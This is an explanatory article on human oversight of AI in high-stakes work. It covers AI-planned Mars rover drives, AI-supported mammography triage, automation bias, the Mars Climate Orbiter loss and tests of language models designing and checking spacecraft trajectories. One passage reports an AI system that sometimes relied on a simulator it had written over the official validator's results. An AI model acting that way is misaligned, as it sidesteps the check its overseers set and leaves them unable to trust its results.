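# Human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses: spacecraft trajectory checks and medical imaging

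## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI aid?

Human oversight of AI is a person's power and duty to examine, correct or stop what an AI system produces. Organisations rely on it where a wrong output could do serious harm. Software drafts a plan or scores an image, and a trained person is responsible for the result. Some tasks in spaceflight and medical imaging now work this way, and a case from each illustrates what the checker does.

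In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent the Perseverance rover on two drives across Mars that an AI model had planned. According to NASA, the team gave Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, orbital photographs and terrain-slope data. The model returned a route made of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Before transmitting the drive commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they also reviewed the route themselves and made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, and they divided the route more precisely there than the model had. This account comes from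 the model's developer and concerns two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, so it is weak evidence of how good such plans usually are.

The other case is a radiologist in southern Sweden reading routine screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gives every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologist sees in her worklist and beside the image. She first reads the image without marks. If the score is 8 or higher, she looks again with marks over the suspicious areas. She can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide jointly. Readers in the trial were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest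 risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Many Swedish regions have since begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

In both jobs, errors are rare, serious and hard to reverse. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the drivers send a whole plan and see the outcome only later. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand and never got free. In the AI arm of MASAI, screening found cancer in 244 of 39,996 women, about six in every thousand. If the reader misses a woman's cancer, she gets a normal result, and the tumour may later appear as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next is due. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

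### Four roles for the AI

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement by at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The definition doesn't specify when the person gets involved, which depends on the AI's role. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) lists three roles for AI in mammography: triage tool, concurrent assistant and independent reader. A fourth possible role is for the AI to act alone.

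Triage means using an AI score, calculated before anyone opens the image, to decide how urgently a case needs reading or how many people should read it. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two readers each judge the same mammogram and a rule settles their disagreements. The MASAI trial kept double reading only for examinations with a score of 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and sent those with scores of 1 to 9 to a single radiologist. That radiologist sees a sorted worklist and can recall any woman on it. But if she overlooks a tumour in an image with a score of 4, and has no doubts that lead her to call a consensus meeting, no colleague will look at the image. The trial barred radiologists with two years' experience or less from the single-reading list.

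A concurrent aid shows its output while the reader is judging the case. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists saw a score for the examination and coloured prompts over suspicious spots, but could still decide either way. The same radiologists had read all the images without AI six weeks earlier, which made it possible to count how often they changed their assessment. A clinic that uses a concurrent aid from the outset has no earlier unaided reading to compare. In MASAI, radiologists saw the overall score from the start but the marks only after a first look.

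An AI that serves as an independent second reader judges the image separately from the people, and the two sides compare results afterwards. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes the usual arrangement without AI, in which two radiologists read without knowing each other's verdict and the most experienced screening radiologist settles disagreements, a step known as arbitration. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added software to such a pair at a German screening unit. The radiologists could not see its result during their own reading. Any examination that the software scored 10 then went to a consensus conference, even if both radiologists had passed it, and they could see the software's result there. The people at the conference could overrule the software, but they had to discuss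 every case it sent them. AI can also replace one of the two radiologists, which a Swedish team led by Karin Dembrower tested, as the trade news site AuntMinnie reported.

When an AI acts alone, its output takes effect before any person sees it. Perseverance does some of its driving this way. Its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, and the signal delay rules out control from Earth. The drivers choose the waypoints beforehand and study the results afterwards, when they can change the next plan but not the completed drive. In mammography, acting alone would mean that a woman received a normal result without any radiologist having looked at her images. Dembrower's team found AI alone to be on a par with double reading, but radiologists also read the images in that study, so no woman depended on the software alone.

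The role of an AI aid depends on how the software is used rather than on the software itself. Transpara, a commercial product, has a stated intended use as a concurrent reading aid. MASAI used it for triage as well, and Lehnen and colleagues used a version that, according to its manufacturer, has the same algorithm as an independent reader. Someone who knows only that a clinic "uses Transpara" therefore knows very little about what its radiologists check.

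### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease or fault that a check detects. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease or fault that the check passes. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease or fault, and it largely determines how likely an alarm is to be right.

Suppose that 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% finds 48 of the cancers and misses 12. If the reader's specificity is 96%, they also wrongly recall 4% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 398. Of the 446 women recalled, 48 have cancer, or about one in nine. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. A reader who cleared all 10,000 women without looking would be right 99.4% of the time, so the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a check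 on rare errors.

Small changes in specificity have a large effect at this prevalence. If specificity rises from 96% to 98.5%, the false recalls in the illustration fall from 398 to about 149, and roughly one recall in four is a cancer. The share of recalls that are cancers varies over about this range in real programmes. In the German study, 15.2% of women recalled by double reading had cancer. In the early results of MASAI, the share was 24.8% with ordinary double reading and 28.3% with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, with specificity of 98.5% in both arms and sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without.

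Measuring those sensitivities took two years of follow-up, because a missed cancer is found only when a doctor later diagnoses it. Individual radiologists face the same delay in learning what they missed. Most of the MASAI radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year. At the rates in the illustration, 5,000 examinations would contain 30 cancers, and a radiologist would miss six of them. When she reads those six examinations, she cannot tell them from the thousands she clears correctly.

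Triage changes the prevalence of cancer in the examinations each reader sees. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which examinations with a score of 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected and 45% of the interval cancers. If the 12 missed cancers in the illustration stand in for interval cancers, these shares imply about 48 cancers among the 1,000 highest-scoring examinations and about 12 among the other 9,000. A reader assigned the high-scoring group would see about one cancer in every 21 examinations, compared with about one in every 750 for a reader assigned the rest.

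Radiologists seem to adjust to how common cancer is in the images they read. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without saying how many cancers to expect. In the original screening, where cancer was as rare as usual, radiologists had read these images with 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The new readers, also without AI, had 81% sensitivity and 67% specificity. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the new readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for raising an alarm. Prevalence may not account for the whole gap, because the new readers were different people and had no earlier images to compare. Even so, a reader's sensitivity in a laboratory set with many cancers is a doubtful guide to the same reader's sensitivity in a screening clinic.

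### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead a person to act on a wrong output, which is called a commission error, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, which is called an omission error. A radiologist makes a commission error by recalling a patient because the software marked a harmless shadow, even though the radiologist had read the image as normal. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a visible tumour because the software gave the image a low score, as does a rover driver who overlooks a sand trap because the simulation raised no warning.

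The term "automation bias" comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Flight computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection that crews used to do, and Mosier and Skitka wanted to know what new mistakes this made possible. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", which have electronic displays, on simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both errors. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

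In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment that isolates the effect. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right but the monitor could be wrong. The monitor failed to announce six events, and these students missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without a monitor. On six other events, the monitor gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the group with the monitor did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. In a follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce either type of error. The students used desktop computers and were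 not airline crews, but Skitka reports that the bias also persisted among pilots working in pairs. Later studies of clinicians have measured it in medical imaging.

The opposite error is to ignore an aid that is right, which is easy to do when most alarms are false. In the German study, the software sent 1,223 examinations to the consensus conference and 102 of them were cancers, so a radiologist who expected a false alarm would have been right eleven times in twelve. MASAI's instruction to recall the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false discourages this error, but it may also encourage commission errors because it makes agreeing with the software the default. Since a design that reduces one kind of error can increase the other, a study that counts only one kind can miss the harm.

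### What the checker can see, how long they have, and whether they may refuse

"A human checks it" means little unless we know the conditions of the check. The EDPS adopts four that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024: the person needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS offers these as practical conditions, which are separate from legal duties of oversight.

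A checker's information matters most when it includes something the AI lacked. NASA says Claude worked from the same imagery and data as human planners, but according to Anthropic, the drivers also had ground-level photographs that Claude never received, and these prompted the one change Anthropic describes. If the drivers had looked only at the orbital images, they might well have approved the same stretch of route. A check is independent when the checker is no more likely to make a mistake on the cases the first worker got wrong than on other cases, and two workers with the same incomplete information do not meet that standard.

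The time a person has to check an AI's work varies widely. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, double reading of one examination took an average of 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it. This counted only the interval between the images appearing and the decision to flag or pass, and an earlier study that they cite measured 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it. By either measurement, the radiologist has far less time than JPL's engineers, who could run a plan through a simulator before committing to it. The engineers may lose some of that time. They estimate that the AI will halve route-planning time, and Anthropic expects part of the saving to go into more drives, each of which will need its own review.

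People who are formally allowed to reject a system's output may be unable to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records, staff were formally responsible for validating each automated debt notice. But they were under pressure from management targets for the number of notices, and many processed them without a proper review.

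## How do engineers check a spacecraft's trajectory?

A spacecraft bound for another planet coasts for almost the whole journey. Engineers adjust its path with a few planned engine or thruster firings, called trajectory correction maneuvers, and they check each one before sending the commands. They developed these checks long before an AI model drafted a rover's route, and the record of their use includes one expensive failure.

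MESSENGER, which NASA flew from 2004 to 2015, was the first spacecraft to orbit Mercury. Six planetary flybys supplied over 91% of the velocity change it needed, and 42 maneuvers kept it on course. *Spacecraft Trajectory Planning and Execution for the MESSENGER Mission* (McAdams, Bryan and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team planned and checked them. Mission designers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory shared the trajectory work with navigators at the company KinetX Aerospace.

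### From tracking data to a planned burn

Navigators work out where a distant spacecraft is from its radio signal. The large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network measure the signal's Doppler shift, which gives the spacecraft's speed along the line to Earth, and its travel time, which gives the distance. These measurements give little direct information about sideways motion, so navigators have to infer it from how the measurements change over days or weeks. On a mission to Mercury, navigators also found the spacecraft's direction in the sky by comparing the signal's arrival at two widely separated stations.

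The next step, orbit determination, turns these measurements into an estimate of the spacecraft's position and velocity. Software uses a model of the forces on the spacecraft, including gravity, the pressure of sunlight and thrust, to predict what the antennas should measure. The differences between the measured and predicted values are called residuals, and the software adjusts its estimates until the residuals are as small as possible. For MESSENGER in orbit, the adjustable quantities included its position and velocity, the reflectivity of its surfaces and the velocity changes from thruster firings. If a force in the model is wrong, the software may compensate by shifting the estimated position or velocity, so the residuals can be small even when the estimate is wrong.

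MESSENGER's navigators then issued an ephemeris, a record of the spacecraft's recent path with a prediction that ran until shortly after the next scheduled maneuver. The designers used it to calculate the burn's start time, direction and change in velocity (ΔV). The burn also had to satisfy other constraints. For example, the sunshade had to face within 12 degrees of the Sun during most maneuvers, or sunlight could have reached sensitive parts. The team also scheduled one large maneuver more than two weeks before the date that needed the least ΔV, because the Sun was about to interfere with communications. The earlier date let engineers monitor the burn from Earth and left time for a second attempt if the first failed.

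### A second team with separate software

For each MESSENGER maneuver, the team that designed it sent the other team a file giving the start time, duration, thrust, direction and fuel flow of each segment of the burn, and the targets the burn was meant to reach. On the way to Mercury, the targets were the time and place of closest approach to the next planet. The second team modelled the burn in its own trajectory software and checked whether the results matched the first team's targets within a small tolerance. For the first 5.2 years, the navigators designed the maneuvers and the mission designers verified them. The teams then swapped roles, starting with the burn that put the spacecraft into orbit, and kept the new arrangement for 5.4 years.

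This comparison can catch a programming mistake, a mistyped duration or a direction given in the wrong coordinate system, because such an error would normally change only one team's answer. The two programs modelled some forces slightly differently and never agreed exactly, so the teams' answers had to match only within a tolerance. Tightening the tolerance catches smaller errors but raises more false alarms, a tradeoff radiologists also face when setting a threshold for recalling patients.

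The comparison can't catch an error in the data both teams used. Both worked from the navigators' orbit determination and the same figures for the spacecraft's mass and engine performance. If the spacecraft had been 50 km from its estimated position, both programs could have started from the wrong place and agreed on the result. The comparison also can't catch a mistaken assumption that both teams share. Before launch, MESSENGER's engineers expected the fuel to settle back to the centre of its tanks after each burn. After the first large maneuver, the spacecraft built up angular momentum faster than they had predicted, and McAdams and colleagues report that later analysis pointed to fuel clinging to baffles at one end of the tanks. The engineers learned this from flight data, because a second calculation with the same assumption would not have revealed the problem.

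The team that flew the Curiosity rover to Mars in 2011–12 made a similar comparison at a later stage. Wong, Kangas and colleagues explain in *Mars Science Laboratory Propulsive Maneuver Design and Execution* that the navigators first calculated an ideal ΔV. The navigation and spacecraft teams then independently worked out how to produce it with the thrusters, and compared their files before anyone sent the final command. In simulations of the fourth maneuver, one file led to a landing 4 metres from the target and the other to a landing 39 metres away, a negligible difference. The agreement was good evidence that the thruster commands would produce the intended ΔV, but since both teams had started from that ΔV, it was no evidence that the ΔV itself was right.

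### Simulation, upload and the burn itself

After a MESSENGER maneuver design passed verification, the guidance and control engineers simulated the burn many times, varying factors such as the centre of gravity, which depends on how much fuel remains and where it sits. They used the results to choose settings that limited risk and error. The operations team then ran the commands on a ground test bed, both for a burn that went to plan and for one that stopped early. The team carried out and reviewed most of these steps twice, first for a preliminary design and then for a final one that used newer tracking data. They had several opportunities to upload the commands, and for most maneuvers they prepared a backup for about a day later.

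MESSENGER also had automatic checks. For example, the software put a maneuver on hold if a required thruster was unavailable at the start time, and other faults during the burn could end it early. But a false or irrelevant alarm just before arrival at Mercury could have cancelled the burn needed to put the spacecraft into orbit. For the last 24 hours, the engineers therefore set the spacecraft to postpone its response to most faults until the burn was over, and they stayed in continuous contact so that they could step in.

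Navigators monitored each burn by its Doppler shift. Before a maneuver on 7 September 2011, they calculated that the residual (the measured shift minus the predicted shift) would be about 1,201 hertz if the engine failed to fire and close to zero if the burn went to plan, with an uncertainty of about 16 hertz. The residuals after the burn were between −0.9 and 1.2 hertz. At 56 hertz per metre per second, that is an error of up to about 2 centimetres per second along the line of sight. Doppler measures only the part of the velocity change along that line, which is ΔV multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the burn and the line. Doppler worked well here because the angle was only 31 degrees, so it measured about 86% of ΔV. It could not directly measure a burn at 90 degrees, where the cosine is zero.

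In the final step, reconstruction, the navigators used tracking data from after the burn to estimate its actual effect. The September maneuver left MESSENGER with a lowest altitude of 200.34 km, against a target of 200 km. Reconstruction can reveal wrong inputs that the two-team comparison misses, because it uses new measurements. For example, if the engine had been weaker than both teams assumed, their programs would still have agreed before the burn, but the tracking data would have shown the shortfall.

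Reconstruction happens after the burn, so engineers can use it only to correct the next one. A failed arrival may leave no chance for another burn, so the MESSENGER team tested parts of the arrival burn on earlier, less critical maneuvers and prepared recovery plans in case the engine stopped early. The spacecraft entered an orbit with a minimum altitude of 207 km, well within the 20 km tolerance around its 200 km target. We can't tell from one success how much the second team contributed, and we can learn more from a failure about what such checks miss.

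### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite and radio relay, in December 1998. JPL navigated it, and the contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated it from Denver. On 23 September 1999, the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars. Its signal disappeared 49 seconds before Mars was expected to block it, and controllers never heard from the spacecraft again. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to an error in units of measurement.

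The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which gradually built up momentum as sunlight pushed on the spacecraft. It fired its thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing also nudged it off course. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated each impulse by a factor of 4.45.

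A hypothetical thruster firing with an impulse of 10 pound-seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, would change the velocity of a 629 kg spacecraft (the orbiter's mass at launch) by about 7.1 centimetres per second. Misreading the 10 as newton-seconds gives 1.6 centimetres per second. This error of 5.5 centimetres per second adds up to nearly 5 km of drift a day if uncorrected.

The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter had a solar array on only one side, so sunlight twisted it more than it would have a symmetrical craft. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over every day to cancel the effect. They later dropped the plan, and nobody told the navigators how this would affect the trajectory.

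On 15 September, the orbiter made its fourth correction maneuver, which should have taken it past Mars at a height of 226 km on its first close approach. Over the following week, the navigators' estimates of that height fell to between 150 and 170 km. About an hour before arrival, with Mars pulling strongly on the spacecraft, they finished processing new tracking data and got an estimate as low as 110 km. The team considered 80 km the lowest survivable height. After the orbiter was lost, the navigators corrected the thruster data, repeated the calculation and got 57 km.

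### Three solutions and one thruster file

As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators checked their work by computing its path in three ways: from Doppler and range data together, from Doppler data alone and from range data alone. The Doppler-only solution consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet than the other two did.

All three solutions relied on radio tracking of the spacecraft from Earth, and they almost certainly used the same thruster file. NASA's board did not list the inputs to each solution, but it described a single file that the navigators used to model the thruster firings, and it called that modelling critical to determining the trajectory. Choosing different tracking data would not have corrected the thruster figures. Three solutions with such a shared error, meaning one fault that misleads several checkers at once, offer much less protection than three independent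 checks.

Solutions that share an error can still disagree, because Doppler and range data constrain the path in different ways and the same wrong force can shift each solution by a different amount. That is probably why the Doppler-only result differed from the others, which makes the disagreement a symptom of the fault, but it did not show the navigators where the fault lay. Most of the thrust from these firings was at right angles to the line of sight, where Doppler can't measure it. It was also at right angles to the flight path, and it lowered the orbiter's approach to Mars.

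The orbiter's own software provided a better check. It calculated the velocity change from each firing, in the correct units, and sent the result to Earth. The navigators did not learn of these figures until long after launch. According to the board, comparing them with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake. The onboard figures came from the same thrusters, but the faulty ground software had not processed them. A check can catch an error only if it avoids the step that introduced it, and the navigators would have had to trace where each number came from to know which checks did so.

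### A disagreement that nobody had to resolve

The navigators had signs of trouble for months. For the first four months of the flight, formatting faults made the thruster files unusable, so the contractor emailed them the times of the firings and they tried to model the effects themselves. They began using the repaired files in April 1999, and within a week they saw that the files underestimated the effect of the firings. They discussed the problem informally and by email but never reported it through JPL's formal Incident, Surprise, Anomaly process, which would have put it on record and required someone to follow it up.

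The navigators were best placed to investigate the discrepancy but had little time to do so. The operations project was running three Mars missions at once, and one navigator and the team's leader handled the orbiter's navigation. The navigation team had joined shortly before launch and had not helped test the ground software. They also assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft they knew well.

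It was also unclear who had the authority to order an answer. According to its second report (NASA, 2000), the board repeatedly asked who the mission manager was and got hesitant replies. One person said the flight operations manager was acting like a mission manager but did not have the title. The project also had no mission assurance manager during the flight. That person's job would have included following up anomaly reports and checking that the thruster file met its specification.

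The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity changes on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the factor of 4.45 came to light two days later. By then everyone knew that something was badly wrong and had no more urgent work, so the same conversation in April might not have saved the mission. Flight teams see many small discrepancies, and most of them don't destroy a spacecraft. The case still supports a rule that doesn't depend on hindsight. When two checks disagree, a named person should have to find out why, or explain in writing why the mission can safely continue without an answer. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, called the mistake a "simple error" and stressed the failure to recognise and correct it.

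### Why the orbiter did not perform a fifth maneuver

The mission plan included a fifth correction maneuver for emergencies. It was meant mainly to raise the orbiter's second close approach to a safe height, but the team could also have used it before arrival to raise the first. The team discussed a request to do so shortly before the arrival sequence began. The Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault* reports that managers refused a final request for the maneuver.

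NASA's board found several reasons for the decision. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for the maneuver, and the arrival sequence already on board left no time to upload the maneuver, carry it out and verify the result. A different orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's move to its working orbit, where NASA needed it as a relay for Mars Polar Lander, due in December. The navigators and the spacecraft operators did not fully understand how badly the orbiter needed the maneuver. The project had set no criteria for using the maneuver and did not fully involve the scientists who knew Mars best.

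The estimate of 110 km was still 30 km above the limit. But the estimate had fallen by at least 56 km in the week after the fourth maneuver and then by at least another 40 km, so the team had little reason to rely on the latest figure. The board criticised the team for doing too little statistical analysis of how far off its estimates could be.

Reluctance to change a plan at the last minute is often sensible, because a rushed command can introduce a new error. MESSENGER's navigators met the same reluctance shortly before arrival at Mercury, when they recommended an adjustment to bring the spacecraft a few kilometres closer to its target. It arrived about 8 km from the ideal point, well within requirements. MESSENGER's error was small compared with its margin, whereas the orbiter's team did not know how large their error was. A team can better judge whether to make a late maneuver if it has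 decided in advance what estimate would justify one and has tested the commands.

### What the board recommended

The board wrote its first report while Mars Polar Lander was still on its way, so most of the recommendations concerned that mission. It asked the project to check the units throughout the spacecraft's design and operation, and to audit all data passing between JPL's navigators and the spacecraft team against the written specifications. It also asked the project to validate the models of small thruster forces and compare the main navigation method with several others. It called for a separate team to process the alternative tracking data and for independent reviewers to examine critical navigation work. The board wanted staff to press any concern as far up the organisation as necessary, and the person who raised it to stay involved until it was formally closed. SpaceNews reported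 Stone's promise that an independent "red team" would approve the closure of every corrective action.

One alternative was to track the lander and a spacecraft already orbiting Mars at nearly the same time. This gives the lander's position relative to something near the planet, so the estimate should depend less on months of accumulated thruster data. JPL did not have the method in operation when Mars Climate Orbiter arrived. NASA later concluded that relying on Earth-based tracking of a single spacecraft was considerably risky, because small unobserved pushes could add up over a long flight. The board also warned that new kinds of data could make the lander's estimated path more uncertain, so the project needed to understand the method before depending on it.

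JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* describes how the lander project added navigators after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter and discovered that its model of the lander's thruster forces was less accurate than it had assumed. The long axis of the expected error region at arrival grew from 10.7 to 19.3 km. The project worried that someone might make a mistake designing the final maneuver from scratch a few hours before entry, so it prepared a series of burns in advance and planned to send the one closest to what the lander needed.

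The lander entered the atmosphere at an angle of 13.10 degrees, close to the target of 13.25 and well within the limits, but it was lost during the descent. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) attributes the crash to unrelated software problems. The extra navigation work may well have helped the lander enter accurately, but this was a single flight with more staff and several new checks, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

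Curiosity's team later agreed on a rule for the fifth maneuver before they needed it, which the orbiter's team had not done. They weighed the risks of a late burn against those of a late update to the landing system, then drew a box around the target on a chart of possible arrival points. If the best estimate of the arrival point fell inside the box, they would leave the trajectory alone. Wong and colleagues report that the estimate fell inside the box and the team cancelled the maneuver.

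## What do space engineers let AI do, and what do they check?

The teams that flew MESSENGER and Curiosity checked every maneuver before they sent the commands. Space engineers now use AI for some related work, and how much people check depends on the job. When an AI drafts a plan on the ground, engineers can review all of it before the spacecraft moves. When an AI tool summarises evidence for a launch decision, people make the decision, but they may not see everything that went into the summary. When software steers a rover around a rock or moves a satellite out of another's way, it acts before anyone on Earth has reviewed the move.

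### The Perseverance drives

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers began by giving Claude the data and experience they had gathered over years of driving the rover. The orbital photographs came from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and the slope data came from digital elevation models, which map the ground's height. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path with waypoints, using ten-metre segments. It criticised its draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language that dates from the earlier Mars Exploration Rover mission.

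The engineers then ran the commands through the digital twin. NASA says this step ensured that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. A compatibility test alone would pass a well-formed command to drive into soft sand. Hazard prediction is more useful, but it is only as good as the terrain in the simulation. If the digital twin used the same orbital data as Claude, its terrain had the same gaps.

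We know least about the engineers' own review. Only Anthropic reports that the changes were minor, and its one example is the corridor between sand ripples. NASA's announcement mentions no changes and says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That may be true of the first draft, but by Anthropic's account the drivers adjusted the route before sending it. Anthropic is also the only source for the engineers' estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time, and it does not say whether the estimate includes the time they spend checking.

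Two successful drives, of 210 and 246 metres, are too few to give a useful error rate. A planner whose routes failed half the time would still complete two in a row one time in four. The drives also tested the whole process of drafting, simulation and correction, so they don't show how Claude's uncorrected routes would have performed. The share of segments that the drivers had to change would be a better measure. The two drives had about 46 ten-metre segments, but neither organisation says how many the drivers changed.

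### Language models that design trajectories

Researchers have also tested language models on planning spacecraft trajectories in simulation. Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026), in *PLUTO*, built a system for planning a rendezvous, in which one spacecraft approaches another. An engineer describes the approach in ordinary words, such as "pass within 5 metres of this point, with no maneuver larger than 2 millimetres per second". A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, translates the request into mathematical constraints. A conventional optimisation program then looks for the trajectory that meets them with the least maneuvering. The program replaces the difficult constraints with simpler approximations, solves the easier problem, and repeats from the new solution.

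The researchers wrote 50 requests and solved each one by hand for comparison. The system returned a trajectory every time, and 47 of the 50 met every requirement. That is a 6% failure rate, but with so few requests, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. Two of the three failures had the same cause. The request allowed the spacecraft to stay on either side of an exclusion plane, and the researchers expected the model to pick one side, which makes the problem easy. Instead, the model tried to allow both sides and wrote constraints that the optimiser could not solve properly.

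The optimiser's convergence status was a useful warning in these cases. All 42 trajectories that fully converged were right. The optimiser stopped early on the other eight requests, and three of those trajectories were wrong. An engineer who reviewed only those eight would have caught every failure, so early stopping had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89% as a sign of a wrong trajectory. Three failures are too few to rely on, though, and convergence doesn't show that the model interpreted the request correctly. If an engineer asks for a 50-metre exclusion zone and the model writes 5 metres, the optimiser may converge on a trajectory that passes too close. Brosius and colleagues therefore plot the constraints alongside the trajectory, so that the user can compare them with the original request.

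Models have done much worse when they had to write the whole calculation themselves. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a problem from the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition, which gives expert teams about four weeks to solve a very hard design task. The task was to design a mission in which a fleet of ships mines asteroids chosen from 60,000 candidates. A system running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code, ran it and received error reports from the competition's official validator, but none of its attempts passed. The most serious and widespread fault was inconsistent units, such as kilometres mixed with metres or days with seconds, the kind of mistake that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter. When a unit error made a calculation fail, the model often misidentified the cause and widened the range of launch dates.

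The models were better at strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each model's plans against 26 criteria written by experienced competitors, and the average score rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer coding mistakes. *HELIOS* (Huang, 2026) describes a newer system that derives the equations for a low-thrust trajectory, writes the code and solves the problem without human help. At best, the code compiled in all 11 cases, but compiling shows only that a computer can build the program. Huang claims agreement with reference solutions for "multiple scenarios", not for all of them. Huang tested eight language models, and their total scores ranged from 250 to 905, so a good result with one model is a poor guide to how another will perform.

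An automatic check can also pass a plan that achieves almost nothing. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 35 planning cases, including satellite photography schedules and communication links but no flight-path checks. A separate program checked whether each plan was physically possible. The two best systems produced valid plans for all 35 cases, and the worst for 23. Yet one of the two best scored an average of 0.25 on stereo imaging, where the best conventional solver scored 96. Its satellites took permissible photographs that often did not form stereo pairs. Ambiguous instructions contributed to some of these failures. Another system sometimes relied on a simulator it had written even after the official program gave different results.

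### Language models as checkers

All these studies tested language models as designers. The closest test of a model as a checker used documents for vibration tests, which show whether a satellite can survive launch. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), two models extracted test conditions from documents and then looked for each other's mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found most of Qwen-plus's errors, but Qwen-plus found none of DeepSeek's and raised many false alarms. The researchers concluded that a second model is useful once its own reliability is known. In their final system, ordinary code compares the two extractions, checks the units, and confirms that each quoted value appears in the source text. No single check caught all the errors the researchers had planted.

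*Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for satellites in low Earth orbit, recommends a similar separation. The language model proposes a series of actions, conventional physics software tests whether they are feasible, and flight software or a ground operator authorises them. Engineers decide in advance how dangerous each type of action is, so the model can't approve its own proposal by judging it safe.

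*OrbitTAMP* (2026), by four of the researchers behind PLUTO, includes a small check of this kind. Ordinary code compares a model's rendezvous plan with the movements explicitly stated in the user's command. If the plan doesn't match, the code rejects it or returns it to the model for revision. The comparison covers only three patterns of movement, such as an approach followed by a departure, so a person or a later check has to catch cases where the model misread other instructions.

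### Advice on whether a mission is ready

NASA used an AI tool called Holy Grail to help judge whether Artemis II, its 2026 flight around the Moon with four astronauts, was ready to fly. Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of the Johnson Space Center, described it in FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness*. His team built the tool with Google's AI in November 2025 for the safety and mission assurance office of NASA's Moon to Mars Program. It searches ten domains of data, finds relationships between them and produces a summary on request. Staff use it to prepare a risk-based recommendation that informs the "go or no-go" decision. LeBlanc says the tool doesn't make that decision or replace the judgment of flight controllers.

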